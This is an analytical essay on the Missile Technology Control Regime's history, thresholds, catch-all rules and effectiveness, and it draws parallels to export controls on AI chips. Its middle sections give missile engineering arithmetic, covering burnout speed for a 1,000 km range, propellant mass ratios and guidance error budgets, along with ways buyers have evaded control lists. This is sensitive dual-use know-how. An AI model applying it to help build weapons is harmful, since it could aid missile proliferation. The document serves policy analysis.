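# Controls on missile components under the Missile Technology Control Regime, and their bearing on AI chip controls

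## What the regime controls and why it was set up

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement among supplier states to apply common export rules to missiles and missile technology. Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced it on 16 April 1987, and thirty-five states now belong. They want to slow the spread of rockets, cruise missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and do so by agreeing on what their own companies may sell abroad. The rules cover finished missiles as well as the parts, materials and equipment used to make them, including certain ball bearings, graphites, propellant mixers and grades of steel.

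The basic science of missiles was already public by 1987. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, Germany had fired V-2 missiles at London in 1944, and engineering students could read about nozzles and gyroscopes in any good technical library. The founding governments focused on component control, meaning export restrictions on the parts, materials and machines used to build a system, and did not try to restrict knowledge that was already public. They reasoned that a state could understand a missile well and still be unable to make one without foreign goods.

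Governments are now taking much the same approach to AI as the regime takes to missiles, by controlling parts rather than principles. Researchers have published a great deal about how AI models work, but few companies can make the hardware, and governments have begun to restrict its export. This hardware includes AI accelerators, which are chips built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models, and the interconnect, which is the set of links that carry data between accelerators so that many can work on one task. Nearly forty years of results from missile controls are available for comparison.

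### What a missile consists of

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its propellant early in flight and then coasts to its target along an arc. A solid-fuel motor or a liquid-fuel engine with tanks propels it, and long-range missiles stack several of these in stages, dropping each one as it empties. The structure (casings, tanks and the joints between stages) must be both strong and very light. Most missiles steer by inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the missile's motion and a computer corrects its course while the engine is still firing. The warhead sits at the front. On longer flights it is usually inside a re-entry vehicle, a heat-resistant shell that separates from the rocket and protects the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

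A space launch vehicle, the rocket that puts a satellite into orbit, needs the same kinds of propulsion, structure and guidance as a ballistic missile. It doesn't need a re-entry vehicle, because the satellite stays in orbit. *Space Power Interests* (Hayes, 1997) calls launchers identical in many respects to intercontinental missiles, and the MTCR describes the technology of the two as "virtually identical". But *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) reports that American intelligence analysts judged in 1995 that converting a launcher into an intercontinental missile would be roughly as hard as developing the missile domestically. Even if they were right, an export official looking at a gyroscope cannot tell which kind of rocket it will fly in.

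### How the regime came about

Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, lists the events that made American officials uneasy about the spread of missile technology from the late 1970s: South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested its SLV-3 launcher in July 1980, and a German company tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. According to Bowen, the concern centred on the programs of Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. Washington suspected all five countries of pursuing nuclear weapons alongside civilian nuclear power. All five also depended on a small number of mostly industrialised suppliers for components, know-how and manufacturing technology, which gave those suppliers some leverage over the programs.

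The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 annual report that buyers could acquire American missile technology "component by component, ostensibly for civilian purposes", through ordinary commercial licensing. In the same years, the Soviet Union was selling complete Scud missiles to Arab clients. Washington had no say over those sales, but Western governments could license the export of Western parts.

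In the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (30 November 1982), President Reagan ordered agencies to prohibit exports that would contribute to a foreign country's strategic missile program. He told them to watch guidance and its software, propellants, propulsion, nozzles, re-entry equipment and missile structure. The order also applied to civilian space programs, since a country could use one to disguise the development of a nuclear-capable missile. Reagan allowed exemptions for friends and allies, including Britain. His stated aim was only to "hinder" the spread of such missiles. Because foreign firms sold comparable goods, he also told officials to find out what was available abroad and to seek the cooperation of the other supplier governments.

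Richard Speier joined the Pentagon that same year to start its Office of Non-Proliferation Policy, and for the next decade he helped design, negotiate and implement the regime. His insider's account, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995), dates the American push for agreement among the Group of Seven industrial democracies (the G7) to late 1982. Vann Van Diepen, who later led the US government's interagency work on the regime, draws from it the lesson that working-level experts built the arrangement from the bottom up, with support from officials just below cabinet rank. Van Diepen also warns that Speier disliked the State Department, so the account is best read as one participant's version of the quarrels inside Washington.

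Formal talks opened in 1983 among France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. Canada and Japan joined later, and the group reached an interim agreement in 1985. Space launchers were the most difficult issue. By Bowen's account, the United States took about 18 months to persuade the others that missile controls would not work unless they covered launchers too. The allies had reason to resist, since they would have to license dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) as well as munitions, would offend developing countries that wanted rockets for satellites, and might damage joint space ventures with states outside the group. Ozga notes that the agreed restrictions closely matched those the United States already applied to its own exporters. Common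 rules also kept any member from profiting from another's restraint.

The founders left out manned aircraft, which can carry a nuclear bomb just as well. A Reagan administration official gave two reasons at the 1987 press conference: missiles offered far more speed and surprise, and the aircraft trade, decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year, had grown too large to control as effectively. The second reason implies that the governments controlled missiles partly because the trade in them was still small enough to control.

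### Two categories and the 300/500 threshold

The regime controls the equipment, materials, software and technology listed in its Annex. The current version, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), is 82 pages long. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km (the 300/500 threshold). It also covers their major subsystems, such as stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles, and the plants that make them. Category II covers everything else on the list.

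The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set a strong presumption of denial for any Category I export, whatever its purpose. Governments may approve one on rare occasions, if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about its use and the exporting government takes responsibility for making sure that the buyer keeps to them. They may not approve exports of factories that make Category I items, which is the regime's only absolute prohibition. A system containing a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or copied.

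Most of the regime's component controls fall under Category II. Bowen explains that this category was aimed at states that could not buy complete missiles, major subsystems or factories abroad and would therefore try to build their own. It covers flow-forming machines, which shape metal into motor cases, as well as propellant mixers, filament-winding machines, maraging steel, fine-grain graphite, accelerometers and vibration test rigs. Most of these items have ordinary industrial uses, so governments decide on exports case by case, and the MTCR states that export licences "are not bans". Governments weigh the buyer's missile and space programs, how much the item would help them, whether the stated end use is believable, and the chance that terrorists could get the item.

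The scope of an entry can depend on a few words. The drafters define a part "specially designed" for a missile as one with no other function or use. A part "designed or modified" for a missile may have other uses, and their example is a titanium-coated pump that could also move corrosive fluids in a chemical plant. "Usable in" is the broadest wording, since any memory circuit built to military specification can work in a guidance system. Controlling only specially designed parts leaves most of the dual-use market open, while controlling every usable part means regulating a good deal of ordinary industry.

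Sources give several reasons for the 300 km and 500 kg figures. Bowen writes that 500 kg corresponded to the minimum weight of an unsophisticated nuclear warhead, and 300 km to the distances that mattered in the most compact theatres of war, chiefly the Middle East. A Canadian government release that Ozga cites gives similar reasons and adds that 300 km was a convenient and achievable figure around which to build controls. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) traces the range to the Soviet Scud, which specialists then regarded as the technological threshold for delivering a nuclear warhead. These accounts are compatible, and on any of them the threshold is a negotiated line that does not mark a sharp physical change.

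The threshold is hard to apply because a rocket with a lighter load flies farther. A missile that carries 800 kg over 280 km falls short of the threshold, but if its owner removes 300 kg of payload, the same engine will carry the remaining 500 kg past 300 km. The partners therefore agreed to take account of the ability to trade payload for range. They also measure range as the most the design could achieve, fully fuelled, on the best trajectory and in still air, and they ignore operational restrictions. A seller therefore cannot avoid the threshold by promising that the buyer will fly the missile only a short way. These rules matter in practice, since Bowen gives a range of 280 km for both the Scud-B and the M-11 that China developed for export.

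Complete rockets and drones that reach 300 km with a smaller payload fall into Category II. The partners later widened the regime to cover chemical and biological warheads, which can be lighter than a crude nuclear one. The United States adopted the new text on 7 January 1993 in its *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers*. Since then, governments have applied a presumption of denial to missiles of any size if they judge that the buyer means to use them for weapons of mass destruction. Each member still interprets the categories for itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* describes how the United States eased its interpretation for large drones in September 2025.

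### Published knowledge and unlisted goods

Under the 2024 Annex, controls do not apply to technology "in the public domain" or to "basic scientific research". Information is in the public domain once someone has made it available with no restriction on sharing it further, even if it is copyrighted, so the exemption covers textbooks. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim.

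The Annex also controls "technology", which it defines narrowly as specific information required for the development, production or use of a listed product. This can be technical data, such as blueprints, plans, models, manuals, formulae and algorithms, or technical assistance, such as instruction, training, skills, consulting and "working knowledge". So a university may teach how a solid-fuel motor burns, but a company needs a licence to send its unpublished drawings for a particular motor case abroad, or to send an engineer to show a foreign crew how to wind one. Information that is already public is not controlled, but even theoretical information, such as formulae and algorithms, can be controlled if its owners have not released it.

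By naming skills and working knowledge, the partners also tried to control tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice or from experienced colleagues and which documents do not fully convey. It is harder to police than machinery because customs officers can inspect a crate but not an engineer's experience. The partners also accept controls on technology only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". They discussed such intangible transfers again in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2017, according to NTI's record of their meetings.

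Buyers can also get around a control list by reading it and ordering a machine just below the specified performance, or a general-purpose part that the list omits. A catch-all control addresses this by requiring a licence for any item, listed or not, that the exporter knows or is told is meant for a program of concern.

During the 1980s, Iraq equipped its weapons programs partly with ordinary industrial goods from Western companies, including some goods that were on no control list. These sales became an embarrassment in Washington after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and led President George H. W. Bush to announce the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990. Under its missile provisions, the U.S. Department of Commerce can require a licence because of who the customer is or what the customer plans to do. It refuses the licence if the export would contribute materially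 to missile proliferation.

In the summer of 1992 the United States urged the other partners to follow, and in 2003 the partners made catch-all controls mandatory for all of them. Under the Guidelines, an exporter needs authorisation if the government tells it that unlisted goods may be intended for a missile that could carry weapons of mass destruction. If the exporter already knows of such a purpose, it must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. Both rules depend on someone knowing what the goods are for, either an intelligence service or a company willing to report its own customer.

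### Membership and enforcement

The MTCR grew from seven founding members to 32 by the end of 1998, and only South Korea (2001), Bulgaria (2004) and India (2016) have joined since. Several members were once targets of its controls, including Argentina, which joined in 1993, and Brazil, Russia and South Africa, which joined in 1995. Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia are adherents, which the MTCR lists separately from its members. China has said it will apply the Guidelines but is not a member, and Iran and North Korea are also outside the regime. Every existing member must consent to a new one, so Italy could hold up India's entry in 2015 over an unrelated dispute about two Italian servicemen.

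The regime is not legally binding. It is an "informal political understanding", in the MTCR's own description, with no provisions for compliance or verification. It has no secretariat, and France circulates the documents. Each government grants or refuses licences under its own legislation, never by group decision. Some analysts blamed the uneven enforcement of the late 1980s on the lack of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Bowen considers that an unrealistic standard for a voluntary arrangement that governments had negotiated in secret.

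The rules have legal force only through national law. The European Union, for example, includes the regime's list in its export regulation, and the November 2025 version still uses the Annex of 14 March 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The United States passed a sanctions law in 1990 aimed at transfers between states outside the regime, and Ozga counts six uses of it by early 1994.

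The main safeguard between members is a "no-undercut" rule, which requires a government to consult any partner that has refused a sale before making a similar sale itself. The rule works only if governments report their refusals. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office found that 65 percent of members were not reporting them on time. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites this figure and adds that slow reporting has continued.

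### What counts as an effect

Claims about the regime's success tend to group different results together. Ozga credits it in a single sentence with cancelled and dismantled programs, delays, higher costs and scarce parts. The Arms Control Association names eight countries whose ballistic missile programs it hindered: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Syria. "Hindered" could mean that a program ended or that it had to pay a middleman ten percent more.

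Prevention, in the strict sense, means that a state never obtained the missile it sought but would have done so without the controls. Delay means that it got the missile later than it otherwise would have. A program became more expensive if its managers spent more to reach the same result, for instance by buying through front companies or building a factory to replace an import. It became less capable if the finished missile had a shorter range, a smaller payload, or worse accuracy or reliability than its builders wanted. A program was unaffected if it went ahead much as it would have anyway, either because other suppliers stepped in or because the builders didn't need foreign parts. Delay, higher cost and lost capability often occur in the same program.

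Ten years after the regime began, Bowen judged that it had dramatically slowed missile proliferation by making missiles more expensive and politically harder to acquire. Alberque and Wright, writing after more than three decades of the regime, agree that it caused delays and raised costs, but they think a determined state that is willing to pay will probably succeed in acquiring advanced missiles. Neither work claims that export controls alone prevent missile programs.

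Attributing any of these outcomes to the controls requires a comparison with what would have happened without them, which nobody has observed. Governments also give up missiles because they run out of money, because a new president dislikes the military leadership, or because an ally pressures them, and several of these pressures affected Argentina's Condor II at once. A cancellation alone is therefore weak evidence that the controls worked. More useful evidence shows which part the builders could not get, how long they went without it, and what they did instead.

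## What rocket textbooks teach and what a missile builder still has to obtain

Component controls can matter only if a state with access to everything published about rockets still lacks something it needs to build a missile. *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems*, a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions until 1995, finds few secrets in basic missile design and refers readers to an ordinary propulsion textbook. It also warns that combining the parts into a usable weapon takes considerable expertise.

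### The arithmetic of a 1,000 km missile

On a flat Earth without air, a missile travels farthest if it leaves at 45 degrees, and it lands at a distance R = v²/g, where v is its speed when the engine stops (the burnout speed) and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a range of 1,000 km, v is about 3.1 km/s. The Earth's curve and the height the missile has gained by burnout change the answer only a little at this range. OTA's figure is about 3 km/s.

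Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, v = u × ln(m₀/m₁), gives the propellant needed to reach that speed, v. The exhaust speed is u, the rocket's mass at launch is m₀, and its mass once the propellant is gone is m₁. With an exhaust speed of 2.45 km/s, the mass ratio m₀/m₁ has to be about 3.6. Propellant then makes up about 72 percent of the launch weight, and everything else, including the warhead, has to fit into the remaining 28 percent.

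That answer leaves out gravity and air resistance, which slow the missile while the engine fires. OTA estimated that with materials and methods like those of the Soviet Scud, propellant can make up only about 75 percent of a rocket's weight. That corresponds to a mass ratio of 4 and a speed of 3.4 km/s. This leaves less than 0.3 km/s to spare for gravity and air resistance, and the weight of the warhead reduces that margin. So a single-stage missile with a range of 1,000 km is close to the limit of Scud technology. Going farther requires lighter structures, better engines or more stages. According to OTA, propellant makes up as much as 90 percent of the weight of each stage in modern intercontinental missiles.

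The range formula also shows why guidance instruments matter. A small change in burnout speed moves the landing point by 2v/g times that change, so at 3.1 km/s, an error of 1 m/s (one part in about 3,100) moves the impact by about 640 m. OTA gives the example of a valve that shuts a quarter of a second late while the missile is gaining 100 m/s every second. The missile ends up 25 m/s too fast and overshoots by about 17 km. A faulty measurement also causes a miss. If an accelerometer misreads by a thousandth of g throughout a one-minute burn, the computer's speed estimate is wrong by 0.6 m/s, and the warhead lands nearly 400 m off.

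From these formulas a builder learns how good the valve and the accelerometer have to be, but not how to make them.

### Making the parts well, and more than once

The principle of inertial guidance is old and public. German engineers steered the V-2 with gyroscopes and simple electrical circuits, years before computers were small enough to fly. A missile builder still has to obtain instruments that stay accurate while the missile shakes and accelerates hard. Aircraft and ships also carry inertial navigators, but OTA explains that these are poor substitutes because they may be too heavy or too large, a missile's acceleration can degrade them, and it may be impossible to align them precisely enough.

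The instruments then have to work with the flight-control system, which turns the computer's corrections into movements of a nozzle or fin. To avoid over-steering, engineers need to know how quickly their missile responds and how much its body bends in flight. Textbooks don't contain those numbers, because they are specific to each design and come largely from testing it. OTA estimated that a builder needs this knowledge, along with a modern computer-controlled guidance package, to keep the typical miss below about 0.3 percent of range. At a range of 1,000 km, that is a miss of 3 km, which allows a velocity error at burnout of less than 5 m/s. Several developing countries' programs had serious trouble integrating guidance with control.

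OTA noted that many solid propellants of the 1950s and 1960s were well understood and that published information about them was easy to find. A country with a chemical industry can probably produce the liquid fuels for a short-range missile. Large solid-fuel motors are harder to manufacture. Workers have to spread a dense powder evenly through a thick liquid, which OTA compares to mixing sand into honey, except that this mixture can explode. The charge must then harden inside the casing without cracks or gaps. A crack exposes extra surface to the flame, so the propellant burns too fast and the motor may burst. Large motors crack more easily than small ones, so a team that makes good small motors can't assume it will make good large ones. Without X-ray or ultrasound equipment to find internal flaws, it must accept that more of its missiles will fail.

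Engineers learn less easily from failures with solid motors than with liquid engines. They can run a liquid engine on a test stand at partial power, shut it off when something goes wrong, refuel it and try again. A solid motor is almost impossible to stop once lit. If it explodes, the team may recover no useful data and may not know whether the design was wrong or only that one motor. Engineers also learn less from taking apart a foreign solid motor than a foreign liquid engine, because the motor reveals little about how the factory made it. Liquid engines, however, require precision machinery. In missiles larger than the Scud, the pumps, valves, injectors and combustion chambers need finer tolerances and better cooling, and their makers need computer-controlled machine tools or very skilled machinists.

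Small steel motor cases are among the easier parts to make. OTA thought that a country with experience of building ships or oil pipelines would have little difficulty with them. Cases for longer-range missiles have to hold higher pressures at high temperature, and extra weight shortens the missile's range. A missile that weighs one tonne at burnout and carries 2.6 tonnes of propellant has the mass ratio of 3.6 from the example above. If its casing is 100 kg heavier, burnout speed falls to just under 3.0 km/s and the range drops from 1,000 km to about 900 km. A builder who can't obtain a material can often use a heavier one and accept a shorter range.

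The shape of a nozzle is also standard textbook material, but its narrowest part has to keep that shape in gas hot enough to wear it away. If it wears unevenly, the thrust changes or points slightly to one side. Most missiles also steer by deflecting the exhaust. The V-2 did this with heat-resistant vanes in the jet, and later designs swivel the engine or the nozzle. Swiveling the nozzle on a solid motor requires a joint that stays flexible next to the flame, which OTA considered hard for developing countries to master in the short run.

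A re-entry vehicle matters more as range grows. The warhead of a 1,000 km missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 3 km/s and slows to about 1 km/s before it hits the ground. The usual protection is an outer layer that burns off gradually and carries the heat away. The principle is well known in the field, but it is difficult to get the layer to burn off evenly, and a lopsided shield can steer the warhead far off course. Engineers find out whether their shield burns evenly by flying it. A blunt shape like that of the early manned space capsules is an easier option. It slows down so quickly that ordinary materials can survive, but it reduces accuracy by several kilometres.

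All these parts then have to work together in flight. China's first medium-range missile failed on its first flight in 1962. According to OTA, the Chinese team ran 17 ground tests before flying it again in 1964, when three launches in a row succeeded. Even after long testing, mature missiles work only about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

### What students and amateurs have built

University rocket teams offer a rough test of how far public knowledge goes. Engineering schools raced informally for about a decade to put a student-built rocket into space, according to Space.com's *USC Students' Rocket Reaches Space in Record-Setting Launch*. A team from the University of Southern California (USC) won on 21 April 2019 with Traveler IV, which reached about 340,000 feet, or 104 km. The margin of error was 5 km, so the team claimed only 90 percent certainty that the rocket had passed 100 km, the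 conventional edge of space. USC Viterbi's *USC Rocket Propulsion Laboratory Shatters Student Altitude Record* (2019) describes the flight as the result of 15 years of development.

The same team broke the amateur altitude record on 20 October 2024 with Aftershock II. The rocket peaked at 470,400 feet (143 km, give or take 8 km) and reached a top speed of 5,283 feet per second (1.6 km/s), according to USC Rocket Propulsion Laboratory's *spaceshot 2024*. A third rocket, Daybreak, reached 101 km on 18 April 2026 and carried small payloads for student groups at three other universities. Its builders saw the flight mainly as proof that they could reach space repeatedly. In *Students Design and Build a Rocket to Carry Payloads to Space* (Bathurst, 2026), the team's leader, Ian McDaniel, points out that the first two successes came five years apart and says the next motor design "might explode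 a motor or two".

These are serious achievements, and they show that rocketry doesn't need secret knowledge, but they are still a long way from a missile. *USC Student Rocket Group Shatters International Amateur Space Record* (Bathurst, 2024) gives Aftershock II's total weight as 330 pounds (150 kg). That is less than a third of the 500 kg payload in the regime's 300/500 threshold, and a fuelled Scud weighs about 40 times as much. Aftershock II's top speed was about half of what a 1,000 km range requires, which is enough for about a quarter of that range because range grows with the square of speed.

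The students' rocket also had no target. They built their own electronics to track it, record data and help them find it afterwards. According to Tech Explorist, their work on active stabilisation, a system that corrects the rocket's attitude in flight, was still at the concept stage in 2019. A rocket can fly very high without such a system. NASA's *Nike Apache Performance Handbook* describes an unguided two-stage rocket that routinely lifted 50 to 100 pounds of instruments to between 160 and 210 km in the 1960s. Altitude is therefore a poor measure of progress towards a weapon. The student rockets also descend by parachute, whereas a warhead has to arrive fast and intact.

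Other teams have run into the difficulties that OTA describes. In May 2018 Princeton students launched a two-stage rocket towards space from New Mexico, but the second stage failed to ignite and the rocket peaked at 47,610 feet, about 15 km (KRWG, *Students with Princeton SpaceShot Team Launch from Spaceport America*, 2018). Liquid engines have proved even harder for amateurs. A Canadian team of about 100 students, then in its 17th year, set the current altitude record for an amateur liquid-fuelled rocket, 63,497 feet (19 km), in the summer of 2026.

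Some amateurs might well go further if American law let them, which is a reason for caution in the other direction. FAA's *Amateur Rockets*, a summary of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, says amateur rockets must stay below 150 km in altitude and below 889,600 newton-seconds in total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time). With the same exhaust speed and flat-Earth formula as before, carrying 500 kg over 300 km would take about 1.2 million newton-seconds, even with a weightless casing, so any rocket at the regime's threshold would exceed the impulse limit. The amateur altitude record is already close to the 150 km limit.

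A larger problem with the comparison is that students in Los Angeles can buy carbon fibre, machine tools and microchips on an open market and consult the astronautical engineers in their own university. Their rockets show what people can do with public knowledge when suppliers are willing to sell to them. A state under export controls may have the same books and more money, but it can't buy these goods as freely.

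### Skill that documents do not carry

Besides parts and published facts, a missile team needs tacit knowledge, an idea the chemist Michael Polanyi developed in the mid-twentieth century, observing that "we can know more than we can tell." In the classic application to weapons, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and bomb designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons depend on people's skills, which equations and diagrams do not capture. If the designers retired without training successors, a later program would have to reinvent much of the work, so the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Ritchie (2023) builds on this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament hard to reverse.

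Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition, which covers only knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody can. Anything written down counts as explicit knowledge, even a closely guarded, unpublished blueprint. A spy can steal the blueprint but not a technician's feel for when a mixture looks wrong.

Nuclear weapons programs provide strong evidence that explicit knowledge is not enough to build a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Michael Aaron Dennis describes what may be the best natural experiment in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation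 of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had full access to the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests fizzled, partly because they had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials. The Soviet Union had stolen plans of the American plutonium bomb but still needed four years to build the industry behind it. Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese bomb design in 1982, but Dennis thinks it hardly sped up the Pakistani program.

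The best-known counter-example also came from Livermore. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but nobody asked them to shape the metal or to assemble and test the device. The experiment therefore showed how much public sources can teach about designing a weapon, but revealed very little about the skill needed to build one.

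Nearly all the evidence for this comes from bombs, so it may not carry over to missiles. MacKenzie had earlier written a history of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie 1990). OTA reported a retired Lockheed missile designer's view that there is always a good deal of "art" in the work, especially in the more sophisticated designs. OTA concluded that documents cannot replace first-hand experience of designing and making missiles. Drawing on a 1991 Stanford University study, it described the mixing and casting of solid propellant as largely empirical, meaning that people learn it by doing it.

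According to the Stanford estimates, a state starting from a rudimentary industrial base would need 300 to 600 experienced and well-coordinated staff to design and produce a Scud-like missile. To learn how to make solid motors for a range of 1,500 km or more, it would need at least 5 to 10 specialists with many years of experience in propellants. If the country already had fairly sophisticated industry, as few as 3 to 10 experienced designers could train a local team to build an advanced missile within about 5 to 10 years. Money is a smaller obstacle for most governments. Hayes gives an early-1990s estimate of $0.4 billion a year for a domestic program to build missiles with ranges above 1,000 km.

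Because there are so few teachers, travel and training are very important. William Webster, then director of the CIA, testified in 1989 that the chief designer of India's Prithvi and Agni missiles, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, had trained at an American rocket range in the 1960s. In October 1992 Russian authorities stopped engineers and technicians who were about to leave for North Korea, reportedly to work on missiles. Students depend on the same kind of teaching. In the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo’s student rocketry team breaks a world record* (2026), a leader of the Canadian liquid-fuel team calls its accumulated expertise an invaluable resource that members pass on to newcomers.

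The argument about tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons also applies to missiles, but less strongly. The Soviet Union sold Scuds to at least eight developing countries, and an owner can take one apart and study it, whereas nobody sells nuclear weapons. A missile program can also practise openly by calling its rockets satellite launchers, while a nuclear test brings international condemnation. Far more people know how to build rockets than nuclear weapons, because civilian space programs train and employ them. As for goods, OTA says missile technologies have more potential suppliers than nuclear ones and are less often purely military. Tacit knowledge is a modest barrier for liquid-fuelled missiles like the Scud, but probably a serious one for large solid motors, because builders learn little from finished examples or failed tests.

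Dennis doubts that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop even a nuclear program. He expects it to cause delay, more early failures and higher costs. It would be surprising if the effect on missiles were stronger. He also points out that equipment can replace skill. Early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, relied on a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine that does the work.

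### The case that the barrier is eroding

If machines can do work that once required skill, a control list based on the parts that were hard to make in 1987 will become less effective as those parts become easier to make. Aaron Karp made this argument in the mid-2000s in *Going Ballistic?*. He wrote that the regime was based on the assumption that blocking a few key technologies was enough, but that these bottlenecks were gradually disappearing as manufacturing spread around the world and electronics replaced delicate mechanical parts. He thought the essential hardware would be within states' reach, so those that didn't acquire intercontinental missiles over the following decade or two would have chosen not to.

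Karp's evidence on propulsion came from hobbyists. One group of Americans had just launched a rocket weighing more than 600 kg, and another had sent a smaller one to almost 80 km. Both used textbook recipes and chemicals from uncontroversial sources. But the large rocket rose only several thousand feet, and the amateur altitude record has risen slowly since then. A private American group reached 380,000 feet in 2004, with a top speed of 5,019 feet per second. Twenty years later, the undergraduate rocket Aftershock II flew 24 percent higher and 5 percent faster. The legal ceiling explains some of this slow progress. The bigger change is that undergraduates can now do what only a dedicated group of enthusiasts had done before.

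His argument about guidance is stronger. Karp wrote that the regime's founders assumed a long-range missile needed a precision inertial navigator, one of the most complicated mechanical objects manufactured. Tiny silicon sensors, cheap enough for carmakers to use in triggering airbags, can now do a similar job. They are not very precise, but position readings from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites can correct their errors, and Karp thought the combination could beat the best purely inertial systems. He goes too far in calling inertial navigation obsolete, because the silicon sensors are themselves inertial instruments and large nuclear missiles still carry precision inertial navigators.

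OTA had been much more sceptical about GPS in 1993. Receivers made for ordinary sale have to shut down above 18 km or 515 m/s, and even a Scud passes both limits before its engine stops. OTA conceded that a country could get around this by making its own receivers. Its other objections were that receivers updated their readings too slowly, that they did not show which way the missile was pointing at the critical moment, and that engineers would still have to turn the readings into steering commands. Receivers have since become much faster, so the objection about updates is now much weaker. Control is still a problem. Cheap electronics have lowered the cost of measuring an error more than the cost of correcting it, because correction depends on knowing how a particular missile bends and responds, and better sensors do not reveal that.

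New manufacturing methods are also making some missile parts easier to produce. In *Limiting the Proliferation of WMD Means of Delivery*, Renaud Chatelus, a former customs officer and nuclear inspector, observes that high-performance materials have become common in consumer goods and that companies now print metal parts for commercial jet engines. Much of this industry has moved to East and South-East Asia, where export controls are newer. He still finds that even the more self-sufficient missile states, including North Korea and Pakistan, face bottlenecks where controls are relevant. This fits the engineering, because each improvement makes older missiles easier to build, but states that want longer range or better accuracy need parts that are still difficult to obtain.

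Some states may be content with an outdated missile. OTA concluded that for most uses of a nuclear weapon by a new missile power, it would matter little whether the missile typically missed by metres or kilometres. A state that accepts this can use cheaper instruments and a blunt re-entry vehicle. Crude workmanship can even help by accident. The Scuds that Iraq lengthened and fired in 1991 tended to break up as they descended, and an engineer at Raytheon, which made the Patriot interceptor, said that the fragments acted as decoys and made the missiles harder to hit.

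Accepting lower performance makes only some of the parts easier to obtain, though. A first-generation nuclear warhead is heavy, so the missile can have poor guidance but still needs a large motor or engine. The warhead is also scarce and very expensive, and OTA expected that a state would want a reliable missile to carry it, which rules out short cuts in flight testing. With conventional explosives, reliability matters less and accuracy matters more. A state can tolerate losing a few missiles, but one that lands 3 km from an airfield achieves nothing of military value. Crude missiles are good enough for terrorising cities with either kind of warhead, but most other uses require the parts that are hard to obtain.

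In *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012), Karp wrote that technical barriers "continuously erode", but he also noted that countries had not worked their way up, one after another, from small research rockets to long-range missiles, as many officials had feared in the 1980s. He argues that governments lost interest as wars between states became rarer and a norm against missile proliferation took hold. Several governments that gave up missiles kept building space launch vehicles, so they had not run out of technical ability. Karp's explanation is plausible, but the record is also consistent with a technical barrier that is higher than he believes and that deterred governments by making missiles slow and expensive to develop.

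## Argentina's Condor II and what stopped it

Former American officials treat the Condor II, a missile that Argentina tried to build in the 1980s, as the regime's clearest success. Michael Hardin, a former senior CIA analyst of missile proliferation, called it "the most successful and significant case study of missile nonproliferation" in a speech in 2000. Robert Walpole, who had followed the program at the State Department, told the Senate in 1999 that American efforts and the regime had "put a stop to the program". Both remarks appear in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010), which draws on press reports, books and declassified files.

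Argentina never flew the Condor II and gave up the parts in 1993. What stopped the program is hard to establish, because between 1988 and 1990 it lost suppliers, foreign money and political support while Argentina's economy collapsed.

### From a short-range rocket to a missile for three countries

The Argentine air force began the Condor program in 1979, under a military government that had recently come close to war with Chile and was competing with Brazil for regional prestige. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Overview*, the air force hired the West German aerospace company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB) through Consen, a Swiss-based group of companies. MBB was to produce the Condor I, a single-stage missile that would carry 400 kg over 150 km. Both figures are below the regime's thresholds of 500 kg and 300 km.

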